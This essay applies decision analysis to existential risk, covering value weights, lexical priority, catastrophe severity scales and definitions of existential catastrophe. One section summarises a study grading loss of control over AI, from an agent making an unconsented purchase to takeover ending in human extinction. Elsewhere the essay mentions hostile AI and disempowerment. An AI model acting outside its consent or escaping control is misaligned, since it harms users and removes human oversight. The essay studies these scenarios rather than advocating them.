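It is therefore better to ask Mara to choose between futures than to ask her for a number. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a trade-off as the gain on one objective that would make up for a shortfall on another. So offer her two futures that both include human survival. In one, the coasts are intact but humans have permanently lost control of their future, with a score of 0.1 for its quality. In the other, the coasts are gone and humanity thrives inland. With her stated weights, the first is worth

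0.8 + 0.1 + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.91

and the second only 0.20.

Mara may well be appalled to learn that she prefers the first. If she would really choose the thriving inland world, and still divides the remaining weight equally, her coastal weight must be below about 0.31. That is well under the flip point of 0.46, so by her own values the forecast does not mean humanity is doomed. She can still say that coastal life is doomed, because the expected loss there is 0.95 whatever weight she gives it.

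The same kind of question shows that the weight on survival is ambiguous. Extinction also ends coastal life and the long future, so the calculation counts it under all three headings. The weight *s* should therefore cover only what survival is worth apart from coastal life and the long future. Someone who wants humanity to survive only because the long future could be wonderful should set *s* near zero and put the weight on *q*.

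According to the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), adding up separate features is valid only if the trade-off between any two does not depend on the level of a third. If a person answers a question about trade-offs with "it depends", this condition may not hold. Mara might give that answer. If humanity had lost control of its future, keeping her home town might matter more to her than it would in a thriving world, because she would have fewer other things to hope for.

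The best reply is to stop adding up features and have people rate whole outcomes. Mara's stated weights imply ratings of 1, 0.2, 0.11 and 0 for the four outcomes. She could replace these with any ratings she preferred and calculate the expected loss directly from them. She would lose the breakdown showing how much of her verdict came from the coasts, but she would no longer have to express her values as a sum.

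### Why a new baseline calls for new weights

A weight applies to a particular range of outcomes, so it should change when the baseline changes that range. A less single-minded Tom might give 0.8 to survival and 0.1 to each of the other features. His total loss is 0.15 on the original scale. If he adopts Ines's baseline but keeps his weights, his loss rises to 0.23, which he still doesn't count as doom.

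But keeping his weights would be a mistake. His 0.1 on the long future used to cover the whole distance from extinction to thriving on Earth. On Ines's scale, that distance is only a tenth of the range. To go on valuing a thriving Earth as much as before, he has to multiply the weight by ten, which gives weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 1. Dividing by their total, so that they again add up to 1, gives about 0.05, 0.42 and 0.53. His total loss is now

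(0.05 × 0.95) + (0.42 × 0.05) + (0.53 × 0.92) ≈ 0.55,

and the forecast counts as doom.

Tom still ranks the four outcomes in the same order and would make the same choices among them. The verdict flipped because the calculation now compares them with a far better future he had not considered. Judging by Monat's review, most people would adjust their weights too little to notice.

Tom can resist by questioning the scale. The Government Analysis Function's guide shows that value can have diminishing returns, using the example of a crisis call center where going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds about 50 points of value, but going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. Tom might similarly think that a thriving Earth already achieves nine tenths of what matters and that settling other stars would add little. He and Ines would then disagree about values, even if they agreed on how many people could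 live among the stars.

Monat recommends setting the ends of each scale by the best and worst that a person can imagine or aspire to, instead of by the available options. People could then state importance directly without correcting for the range. This is practical for the price of a television, because the buyer can probably say what would be a bargain and what would be outrageous. It helps much less with the long-run future, because Tom and Ines disagree about what the best possible future would be.

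### Can survival be beyond any trade-off?

In a weighted sum, enough of one good can always make up for the loss of another. But some people think nothing could make up for human extinction. They may also care about the coasts, but only when choosing between futures with the same risk of extinction. Philosophers call this lexical priority, by analogy with a dictionary, which sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters are the same.

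*Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*, by Bartha and DesRoches, builds a decision rule on this idea for catastrophes in general. Under this rule, the best option is the one with the lowest probability of catastrophe, and ordinary costs and benefits matter only for breaking ties.

The main difficulty is what to do about small probabilities. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three possible policies, and each has an unwelcome result for survival:

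- No risk is acceptable. Almost any action has some tiny chance of contributing to extinction, so this consideration would override every other good in nearly every decision.
- Only certain extinction is beyond trade-offs. Extinction is never certain in advance within any period that matters for a decision, so the special status of survival would never apply.
- A risk is unacceptable above some limit, say 10 percent. Two projects that each carried an independent 6 percent risk would then be acceptable separately but not together, since the combined risk is 1 − 0.94² = 11.6 percent.

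*A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson, 2024) raises a further problem, about setting a threshold for catastrophe. Suppose a government will accept any number of patients in intensive care below *x* for a large enough economic gain, but will accept no chance of *x* patients for any gain at all. If an unreliable expert then raises the forecast by one patient, to exactly *x*, the government must ignore every economic benefit. Stefánsson argues that making the limit vague does not help, because the government may then cycle among its options without settling on one, or find that none of them is permissible.

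Absolute priority is easiest to defend when the outcome is extinction. Stefánsson grants that humanity dying out may differ in kind from humanity almost dying out, in a way that one patient more or less does not, though he notes a referee's objection that what matters may simply be how many people ever live. Huemer's combined projects are also less of a problem for a verdict than for a choice, because a forecast already includes the risk from everything people are expected to do. A person can therefore apply the 10 percent limit once, to the total. That limit is arbitrary, as α is, but under it a forecast with a 5 percent chance of extinction does not count as doom.

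Bartha and DesRoches also offer a practical defense, which Stefánsson partly accepts. When nobody can estimate probabilities and values precisely, a simple rule that puts catastrophe first may lead to better decisions than an elaborate calculation with made-up inputs. Ordinary expected value also has awkward results. It can favor a tiny chance of creating a vast number of future lives over saving one life for certain, as Wilkinson (2022) describes in *In defence of fanaticism*.

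Many people who say a value is absolute may not mean it. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, interviewed 50 students about 13 acts, such as cutting down an old-growth forest. On average, the students answered 57 percent of the time that the act was never acceptable, however great the benefits. When asked for counterexamples, they could think of one for about half of these answers, but they changed only about 10 percent of them. In later experiments, people's absolute values weakened when the harm was smaller or less likely.

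None of the 13 acts involved human extinction, so the study cannot show that people would bargain over survival. It suggests that when people say "no matter what", they often have a large and likely harm in mind. Baron's earlier paper with Spranca, *Protected Values* (1997), proposes that such statements express rules about actions rather than judgments of consequences. If so, someone could refuse on principle to take part in any act that risks extinction and still weigh survival against other goods when judging a forecast.

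### What if the goods cannot be compared?

A more modest objection is that there may be no right number for the worth of a fishing town relative to the next billion years. A person who feels this way has no idea what weight to give the town, which is different from giving it zero or infinite weight.

People may be able to compare two outcomes even when they find it difficult. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* cites research by Jane Beattie on choices such as accepting a higher risk of cancer for a lower risk of osteoporosis. People said they could not reliably compare the two risks, yet their judgments were often consistent. This is some evidence that they could compare them, but not proof, since people can also be consistent by following an arbitrary rule of thumb.

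A stronger reply is that a verdict rarely needs an exact weight. If Mara can say only that the coasts deserve between 0.55 and 0.9 of her concern, the forecast is doom at every weight in that range. If her range is 0.1 to 0.4, no weight in it makes the forecast doom. The verdict is unsettled only if her range includes the flip point, and then "I can't say" is accurate. Someone who can't give even a range can still report the three expected losses separately, which is more informative than the word "doomed".

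### Whose weights should count?

A verdict about one's own hopes needs only one's own weights. Claims about humanity are harder, because they seem to speak for everyone.

Cremer and Kemp argue that research on existential risk has relied too heavily on the values of a small group. They say its most influential approach combines total utilitarianism (which seeks the greatest possible sum of well-being), transhumanism (which hopes for beings with better lives than ours), and the view that the far future matters most. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, a broader group that includes utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 percent of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to use surveys and public deliberation to study what the wider public values.

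They concede that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. A person can also value the long future without being a utilitarian or a transhumanist, so the surveys do not show how few people share Ines's weights. But even if Ines is right about what matters, she should not present her verdict as a technical finding about humanity.

Groups that need a single answer can combine their weights. In one procedure that Parnell and Trainor describe, each person divides 100 points among the features, those with unusual weights explain them, and the group votes again until it agrees on a ranking. The group then averages the points. The 100-point cap also limits the influence of absolute values. Baron and Leshner warn that if one person claims that a forest is infinitely valuable, the average is infinite whatever anyone else thinks. Under the cap, that person can give the forest at most 100 points.

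Averaging the original weights of Mara, Tom and Ines gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. On the original baseline the total loss is 0.36, so the group would say that humanity is not doomed. If two of Mara's neighbors join and share her weights, the loss rises to 0.53 and the verdict changes to doomed. Even with a fixed rule for combining weights, then, the verdict depends on who takes part. Future people cannot take part, although they have the most at stake in the long future.

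When disagreement about the weights remains, Parnell and Trainor recommend checking whether it affects the result, which it often does not. It might well affect a forecast of doom, and it is then sensible to report the verdicts separately. For example, "doomed by the values of most people in this town" is clumsier than "doomed", but other people can check whether it is true.

### Disagreements about facts

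Two people with identical weights can also reach opposite verdicts. Suppose Mara's sister shares Mara's original weights but expects engineers to save many more coasts, and puts the chance of thriving with coasts at 0.5 and without them at 0.3. Her expected coastal loss falls to 0.5 and her total loss to 0.42. The sisters should discuss sea walls and the speed of melting ice, because evidence about these could bring them to agree. That evidence would not settle Mara's dispute with Tom, who already accepts her forecast.

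People also differ in which facts would change their verdict. Tom would change his only if the chance of extinction rose above 50 percent. Mara would keep her original verdict even if she learned that extinction was impossible, because what happens to the coasts is enough to put her over the threshold.

The Government Analysis Function recommends that subject experts supply evidence about how each option would perform and leave preferences to others, to keep the two kinds of disagreement apart. Cremer and Kemp similarly want to separate the ethics of extinction from the analysis of how it might happen. The separation can't be complete, because somebody has to decide which features to score before the experts can begin. If the list left out coastal life, Mara would lose the argument before any scoring took place.

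Some scores also mix fact and value. The 0.1 for disempowered survival combines a guess about how people would live without control of their future with a judgment of how bad that would be. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal Effective Altruism Forum poll about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's), about 80 percent of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. Those respondents may have expected a comfortable life under benevolent machines, or they may have expected a bleak one and reserved the word for extinction. The difference would hardly matter in the invented forecast, at least on the original baseline. Even if disempowerment scored 0, someone who cared only about the long future would have an expected loss of 0.2. That person could reach a verdict of doom only by arguing that disempowerment or extinction was much more likely.

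## Do catastrophes form a single scale of severity?

A weighted sum scores outcomes only for the person whose weights it uses. Several researchers have proposed scales meant for everyone, ranging from minor disasters to extinction or something worse. If one of these scales worked, people could agree on how bad a forecast was without first comparing their values.

### Order, distance and partial order

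A ranking puts outcomes in order from better to worse, while a measurement also gives the distances between them. The finishing order of a race doesn't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour, but the finishing times do. Numbering three catastrophes 1, 2 and 3 doesn't make the gaps between them equal, because 1, 2 and 300 would give the same order.

Gambles can measure how much worse a person considers one outcome than another. Suppose someone is indifferent between the certain death of half of humanity, followed by recovery, and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance that nothing bad happens. If extinction scores 1 and no catastrophe scores 0, the death of half of humanity scores 0.1 for that person. Ines might be indifferent only when the chance of extinction is 1 percent, which gives a score of 0.01. They rank the three outcomes in the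 same order, but the first person's score for the death of half of humanity is ten times Ines's.

A partial order ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. It often arises when outcomes differ in several ways. Suppose catastrophes differ in how many people they kill and how long the damage lasts. A catastrophe that is worse on both counts is worse overall. But if one catastrophe kills more people and another does longer-lasting damage, this rule doesn't rank them.

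Being unable to rank two catastrophes is different from judging them equally bad. If they were equally bad, one extra death in either would make it the worse of the two. But if a war kills a billion people and does fairly brief damage, while another disaster kills fewer people and does damage for centuries, adding one death to the war makes them no easier to compare.

The more dimensions there are, the fewer pairs the rule can rank. If two outcomes have random, independent scores on *k* dimensions, the chance that one of them is worse on every dimension is

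2 × (1/2)^*k*,

which is one half for two dimensions and one quarter for three. Real disasters do better than this, because whatever kills more people usually does more damage of other kinds as well.

### Counting deaths

Deaths are the easiest loss to put on a scale. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which proposes research on the worst that climate change could do, defines three levels of risk. Global decimation risk is the probability of losing at least 10 percent of the world's people, and global catastrophic risk is the probability of losing 25 percent. Both definitions also require severe disruption of vital systems, such as the food supply, within years or decades. The third level is extinction. With a little over 8 billion people alive, the first two thresholds are about 800 million and 2 billion deaths.

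Kemp and colleagues chose 10 percent to mark a loss that has precedents and 25 percent to mark one that doesn't, and they call both figures partly arbitrary. Turchin and Denkenberger (2017), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, use "global catastrophe" for anything that kills at least a billion people, or around 10 percent of the population. They would apply the term to an event that killed 15 percent, which counts only as decimation in *Climate Endgame*, but both sets of definitions put events in the same order of severity.

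Deaths can be measured on a numerical scale, but 2 billion deaths aren't necessarily twice as bad as 1 billion, and Kemp and colleagues don't claim they are. They say that illness and cultural and economic loss also need considering. Their definition of societal collapse requires states to fragment or fail and societies to suffer a lasting loss of capital and identity, which can then lead to many deaths, but it sets no minimum death toll. A collapse could therefore happen at several different points on the scale of deaths.

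They avoid the usual definition of existential risk, a threat to humanity's long-term potential, because people would have to settle what they value in the long term to apply it. Cremer and Kemp object to value-based definitions for a similar reason. Counting deaths is a sensible way to start research without settling that question. But using the death toll to judge which outcome is worse assumes that no other difference between the outcomes outweighs the difference in deaths, which is a value judgment.

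### Counting the damage to the world

An informal scale from online discussions of existential risk has seven levels of permanent damage, with recoverable disasters at zero:

| Level | Kind of catastrophe | What the world loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recoverable | nothing permanently, even if 100 million people die in a war |
| 1 | Economic | global industry, shipping and large-scale farming |
| 2 | Communications | regular contact between regions and continents |
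| 3 | Knowledge | much of human culture and technology |
| 4 | Human | the human species |
| 5 | Biosphere | all known life |
| 6 | Galactic | Earth and all nearby space |
| 7 | Universal | everything that exists |

From level 4 upward, each loss includes the ones before it. Destroying all known life, for example, would also kill every human. Turchin and Denkenberger similarly argue that the end of all life on Earth must be at least as bad as human extinction, and probably worse, because no other civilization could then arise here.

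That reasoning assumes the things lost were good. In an online discussion of their paper, one of the two authors compared hostile AI with vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy the universe at the speed of light. The author wrote that vacuum decay would be worse, "at least if you think the future will be net positive". A pessimist who expected other civilizations to contain mostly suffering might prefer level 7 to level 4. Someone who cares only about humans would consider levels 4 to 7 equally bad.

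Below level 4, the losses don't include one another. A government could burn the libraries while the telephones still worked, which would destroy knowledge but not communications. The level numbers also don't measure how much worse one level is than another. The step from 3 to 4 ends humanity, and the step from 4 to 5 removes the animals and plants that would have outlived it, but there is no reason to think the two steps are equally bad.

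### Putting severity on two axes

Bostrom's 2002 grid classifies disasters separately by how many people they affect and how badly they affect each person. Its six cells cover personal, local and global risks, each either endurable or terminal. The revised grid in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) adds disasters that affect many generations ("trans-generational") or nearly all future ones ("pan-generational"). It also replaces "terminal" with "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life.

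| Scope | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | aging |
| Trans-generational | a dark age | a global tyranny that eventually ends |
| Pan-generational | destruction of cultural heritage | existential catastrophe |

There is also a column for imperceptible harms, such as losing one hair or warming the planet by 0.01°C.

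Bostrom writes that, at equal probability, a risk becomes more serious as its scope and severity increase. This partial order ranks genocide above a recession, but it doesn't rank genocide against a thinner ozone layer, which affects more people less badly. Nearly everyone would call the genocide worse, so people can use their values to rank pairs that the partial order doesn't.

Bostrom has to add assumptions about value to get a complete ranking. He says that the seriousness of a risk depends on a standard of evaluation, and for simplicity he assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that it doesn't matter when people live. With these assumptions, one could in principle add up the loss in any cell and measure how far apart the cells are. But the ranking would then depend mostly on the assumptions, and someone who rejected them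 would be left with the partial order.

The columns also contain a value judgment, because "crushing" covers both death and a drastically worse life. This is partly why Bostrom can describe some permanent failures that humanity survives as "of comparable seriousness" to extinction. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, finds it hard to tell whether annihilation would be worse than a serious, permanent harm that people survive.

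Torres also objects that the scope axis mixes space with time. No row describes a harmful mutation that a person survives and passes on to every later generation of the family. Torres splits scope into the number of people affected at one time and the number of generations affected. This gives the mutation a place in the grid but adds a third dimension, so fewer pairs of catastrophes can be ranked by their position alone.

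Extinction need not be the most extreme outcome on Bostrom's grid of scope and severity either. He notes that one could extend the axes to "cosmic" scope and "hellish" severity, since some theories of value allow for states much worse than death. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), a talk by Max Daniel, defines s-risks as risks of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. People who think that life can't be worse than nonexistence would reject extending the grid this way. Daniel replies that we commonly think life is already worse than nonexistence for chickens in battery cages.

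In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade events in which people lose control of an AI system on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity covers how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes as it falls, rather than standing the fallen ones back up. A disaster that soon ends but does irreparable damage could therefore have low persistence.

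They distinguish three degrees. "Deviation" covers small harms that are easy to contain, such as an AI agent making a purchase without the user's consent. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can eventually contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. In 130 works, they found 12 scenarios concrete enough to plot. Eight were bounded and four were strict.

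Stix and colleagues used their estimate of each scenario's economic cost for both axes of the graph, severity and persistence, because the scenarios gave too little detail to estimate persistence separately. Every point therefore lies on a diagonal line, and the graph can't show a disaster that is severe but brief.

The distances on the graph are also misleading as distances in badness. A cost of $1 scores 0, and $550 trillion scores 100. In between, the score is

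100 × log₁₀(cost) / log₁₀(550 trillion),

so each extra point multiplies the cost by about 1.4. A $23 million accident scores 50, halfway to human extinction. A scale like this is useful for fitting very different costs onto one graph, but nobody should conclude that two such accidents are as bad as the end of humanity. The top figure is also low for extinction, at less than $70,000 for each person now alive. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost may not be the perfect proxy and suggest that later work could measure health or well-being.

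### Grading probability instead of severity

Some scales that look like measures of severity actually measure how likely a disaster is and how much people should do about it. Turchin and Denkenberger modeled theirs on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to communicate the danger from asteroids. They give six colors to the risk of human extinction in the next 100 years:

| Color | Probability | Matching level of prevention | Example |
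|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | imminent | an economy on an extreme war footing | a crisis about to start a world war |
| Red | 10–100% | rationing and strict regulation | failure to control AI |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | full-scale nuclear war |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | major programs, such as a carbon tax | eruption of a supervolcano |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | minor tax incentives | impact of a large asteroid |
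| White | below 0.00001% | none | the Sun becoming a red giant |

The examples in this table all concern extinction, so their outcomes are roughly the same. The Sun's swelling is rated white, although it will be fatal to life on Earth, because it will not happen in the next century. Most bands span two orders of magnitude because Turchin and Denkenberger think greater precision would be meaningless and would rarely change what people should do. For example, an asteroid with a 5 percent chance of hitting Earth calls for nearly the same response as one with a 25 percent chance.

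A second table sorts risks by size as well, from a billion deaths to the destruction of every civilization in the visible universe. To connect smaller disasters with extinction, Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that any global catastrophe has at least a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and that a collapse of civilization has a 10 percent chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. They put the chance of a natural pandemic killing a tenth of humanity this century at 10 percent. Multiplying that by the 1 percent chance of extinction gives a 0.1 percent risk, the top of the yellow band, which is where they place natural pandemics.

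This calculation counts 800 million deaths only as a possible route to extinction. A person who also cares about the deaths themselves would have to count them separately. Experts using the scale can do this by raising or lowering a color to reflect severity or other considerations, but there are few rules for doing so. Two groups of experts could therefore agree on every probability and still choose different colors.

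### Endpoints with no common scale

A different response is to treat existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints instead of a linear scale of damage, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) do in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They consider three: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment. The first concerns whether humans are alive, the second whether they can maintain or rebuild a viable civilization, and the third whether they have meaningful influence over the future.

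Sienicki and Sienicki write that these features "need not share a scale". A large, healthy population could be permanently disempowered, while the survivors of a catastrophe with an enormous death toll might still have a good chance of rebuilding. So mortality alone can't measure how bad an existential catastrophe is. The three features together aren't enough either, because two societies in equally poor condition may have very different prospects. A society that has kept its knowledge and ability to organize may collapse only temporarily.

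Adding up the probabilities does not turn the endpoints into a scale either. If there is a 90 percent chance of avoiding each of the three, the chance of avoiding all of them could be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent, depending on how much they overlap. Even with the exact figure, we would be counting all three as equally bad.

Extinction, collapse and disempowerment are separate endpoints, as Sienicki and Sienicki say, but a person can still rank them by deciding how much weight to give each feature of the future. Those weights don't follow from the descriptions of the endpoints.

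### Billions of deaths or a permanent tyranny?

Which of the following two imagined futures is worse depends on the scale used to compare them. In one, a pandemic kills 4 billion people, about half of everyone alive, and the survivors rebuild a free and prosperous civilization. In the other, a world government kills 10 million people as it takes power, and nobody ever overthrows it. Its subjects are well fed and healthy, but they can't speak freely, choose their rulers or leave.

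| Scale | Pandemic and recovery | Permanent tyranny | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Climate Endgame* terms | global catastrophe, if food or other vital systems also fail | below the lowest threshold | the pandemic |
| Seven-level scale | level 0 | no matching level | no ranking |
| Bostrom's grid | global and crushing | pan-generational, and either endurable or crushing | the tyranny if it is crushing; otherwise no ranking |
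| Severity and persistence, if AI causes both | more severe | more persistent | no ranking |
| Turchin and Denkenberger's colors | depends on its probability | no color of its own | no ranking |
| Separate endpoints | none reached | perhaps disempowerment | only the tyranny could be existential, but no severity ranking |

Using cost as the measure might change the result for severity and persistence. A tyranny that kept the factories running could cost little, and the pandemic would then look worse. The result for separate endpoints is uncertain because Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence is divided among people. If the tyrants are human, some humans still control the future, so whether humanity has lost its influence depends on whether everyone must have influence or it is enough that some people do.

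When tyranny is judged the worse catastrophe, the reason is how long it lasts. Bostrom classifies a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade as an endurable global risk, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. The economist Bryan Caplan similarly says in an Econlib post (2005) that totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk if its regimes are bound to be short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and life in China became relatively normal after Mao died. But if these endings were lucky accidents, he thinks totalitarianism is one of the most important risks to prevent. In a later Econlib post (2008), he gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years.

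A simple calculation shows how duration can outweigh deaths. Suppose each person killed in the pandemic would otherwise have lived another 40 years. The loss is

4 billion × 40 = 160 billion years of life.

If a year under the tyranny is worth 10 percent less than a year of freedom, the regime destroys the equivalent of 0.8 billion years of life annually among its 8 billion subjects, so its total harm exceeds the pandemic's after 200 years. If life under it is only 1 percent worse, this takes 2,000 years. A regime lasting a thousand years would do more harm than the pandemic if life under it were more than 2 percent worse. The 10 million people killed at the start barely affect these results. Counting the people never born because of the pandemic would delay the point at which the tyranny becomes worse but not prevent it, as long as humanity fully recovers and the tyranny lasts long enough.

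The calculation assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as one today. If its value instead falls by 1 percent for each year of delay, the tyranny's total loss never exceeds about 80 billion years of life, even if the regime lasts forever. The pandemic's loss is about 131 billion, so the pandemic is then worse. The tyranny would be the worse of the two again only if life under it were at least 16 percent worse than life in freedom.

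Both versions also assume that a small loss to many people can add up to more than the deaths of billions. Someone who rejects this might say that no amount of censorship is as bad as killing half of humanity. Another person might think that everyone has a right to freedom, and that its permanent loss shouldn't be measured in equivalent years of life. Tom, who cares only about humanity's survival, would consider the two futures equally good unless one made later extinction more likely.

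### When a severity scale works

A pandemic that kills 2 billion people is worse than one that kills 1 billion, all else being equal. Almost everyone can accept this, provided that the lives lost would have been worth living. All else is rarely equal, but the larger pandemic would probably also do more damage to food supplies and governments, which supports the same ranking. A scale based on deaths is therefore quite reliable for comparing similar disasters. It becomes unreliable when one outcome is worse in some ways and better in others, as with the pandemic and the tyranny.

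People with different values can still agree on part of the order. From better to worse, they could accept both of these sequences:

- No catastrophe; 1 billion deaths with recovery; 4 billion deaths with recovery; 4 billion deaths followed by permanent tyranny.
- No catastrophe; permanent tyranny with 10 million deaths; permanent tyranny with 4 billion deaths.

The two sequences start and end with the same outcomes, but we cannot tell from either whether 4 billion deaths followed by recovery are worse than a permanent tyranny that kills 10 million people. Extinction is worse than the 4 billion deaths with recovery, but it is worse than the tyranny only if life under the tyranny is better than no life at all.

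## Can an existential catastrophe be defined without choosing values?

The usual idea of an existential catastrophe includes both extinction and permanent tyranny, but people with different values may not agree that both are terrible. One might hope to define the term neutrally first and argue later about which outcomes are bad. Greaves surveys possible definitions, starting with the most neutral, and tests each against awkward cases.

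### Definitions based on extinction

Greaves rejects the simplest candidate, the extinction of the human species, because only premature extinction matters and successors could carry on in our place. "The extinction of intelligent, sentient life on Earth" would not be right either. An empty Earth would be no catastrophe if people had moved to other planets before it became uninhabitable. If everyone died, the survival of unrelated aliens elsewhere would not make up for it. Her best version is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

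Most of that phrase is descriptive, but Greaves chose the words on moral grounds. She includes sentience because it gives humans an unusually high capacity for well-being, and intelligence because it lets us raise living standards and perhaps settle other planets. Even these words don't quite capture what she cares about, because in her view it need not be a catastrophe if machines with no feelings replaced us and then created huge numbers of happy beings of some other kind. *Existential risks are not just about humanity* quotes Toby Ord making a similar allowance, since he means "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to.

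The word "premature" also requires a standard. Bostrom counts extinction as premature if it comes before technological maturity, the point at which a civilization's productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible. That point can be described without calling it good, but someone who saw no value in such capabilities would have no reason to use it as the standard.

More seriously, a definition based on extinction leaves out too much. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that nobody can escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano stops farming for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, but the regime had done most of the damage when it took over. Greaves also wants to include other survivable disasters, such as a nuclear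 war that leaves a small population in permanent poverty, or climate change that permanently reduces the number of people Earth can support.

### Loss of value

Greaves next considers defining an existential catastrophe as any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. That value is whatever would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. It includes our effects on other animals, but not the pleasures of aliens who never hear of us, because those don't depend on whether we survive.

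Greaves tests this definition with a case in which someone helps a stranger across the road. The small delay affects who is born afterward, and a century later one of those people becomes a permanent world dictator. Under the definition, helping the stranger counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not clearly wrong, since it gives nobody a reason to stop helping strangers. For all anyone could have known, refusing to help was just as likely to produce a dictator.

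Counting only the harm that is part of the event itself, as deaths are part of a tsunami, would exclude the good deed. But it would also exclude the main examples of existential catastrophe, because most of the loss from extinction or permanent tyranny comes afterward.

A definition based on what actually happens also makes it hard to classify events at the time. The subjects of a new world dictatorship could say only that it was probably an existential catastrophe, because it could always fall the next year.

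### Loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves makes this more exact. Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) its expected value if event C happens, and E(X) its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. Event C is an existential catastrophe if

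E − E(C) > α × [E − E(X)].

In words, the event must lower expected value by more than α times as much as immediate extinction would.

Suppose the future has an expected value of 1,000 units, 200 of which would remain without humans because other animals would live on. Immediate extinction would then reduce the expected value by 800 units. A nuclear war that left its survivors in permanent poverty might reduce it by 600, to 400. The war is an existential catastrophe if α is 50 percent, since the loss exceeds half of 800, but not if α is 90 percent, which raises the threshold to 720.

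The inequality uses only differences between the figures, so adding 1,000 to each one would change neither verdict. People can therefore apply the inequality without agreeing on which future has a value of zero.

Greaves leaves α vague on purpose, because the idea of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. This describes the concept fairly, but it causes trouble when people add up risks, because two researchers who agreed about all of a war's effects could still disagree about whether to include it in the total.

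### Is bad news a catastrophe?

Expected value depends on probabilities, and Greaves prefers to use the ones that a person's evidence supports. She then has to explain how an event "brings about" a change in those probabilities. In her case "Secret lock-in", a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and makes most people's lives grim. People organize a resistance and hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes, but powerful AI technology has made it permanent, and only its inner core knows this. If everyone else found out, would the discovery be an existential catastrophe?

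Suppose people put the chance that the regime is permanent at 10 percent. The future is worth 100 if the regime falls and 0 if it doesn't, and extinction is also worth 0. The expected value is then 90. One way to assess the discovery is by conditioning, which means updating on it as news. If the news raises the chance of permanence to 99 percent, the expected value drops to 1, and the discovery itself meets the test for an existential catastrophe.

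That seems wrong, because the regime was permanent before anyone found out. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, in which one considers only what an event would cause. Finding out is evidence that the regime is permanent, but it doesn't make the regime any harder to overthrow, so the chance of permanence stays at 10 percent and the expected value at 90.

The takeover still counts as an existential catastrophe if the full description, including the dictatorship's permanence, is used. Expected value falls to 0 if we suppose that a permanent dictatorship takes power, but it falls far less if we suppose only that some dictatorship takes power, with a 10 percent chance that it is permanent.

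Greaves admits that conditioning would probably do little practical harm here, since it gives nobody a good reason to spend money on preventing the discovery. Imaging has its own difficulty. Once everyone has known about a permanent dictatorship for ten years, their probabilities already include it, so supposing that it happened does not lower expected value. She responds by judging the takeover by the evidence people had beforehand.

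Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid this problem by using objective probabilities, since a regime can be almost certain to last whatever anyone believes. But someone then has to choose which theory to take the probability from. A physicist and a political scientist might give the same government different chances of falling because they describe it differently. Greaves finds this complication unhelpful.

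### Loss of potential

Most writers on existential risk define an existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential. Bostrom's 2013 definition covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) shortens this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, since extinction would also destroy that potential.

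Potential might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves tests this reading with "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", in which a totalitarian regime will very probably rule the world until humanity dies out, but people have about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing it. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential. Greaves thinks the takeover should still count as an existential catastrophe. Strictly speaking, the best future would remain possible even after extinction, because a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom for atom.

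The expected-value definition handles the escape hatch easily. Let a free future be worth 100, a future under the regime 5 and extinction 0. If people had been sure of a free future, the takeover lowers expected value from 100 to

(0.99 × 5) + (0.01 × 100) = 5.95,

a loss of 94 percent, which is enough at either value of α.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss a similar regime and add that later losing the last hope of escape would be a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value would be lost too. With the numbers above, however, expected value would fall only from 5.95 to 5. They are right only if a future under the regime is worth less than about a hundredth of a free one.

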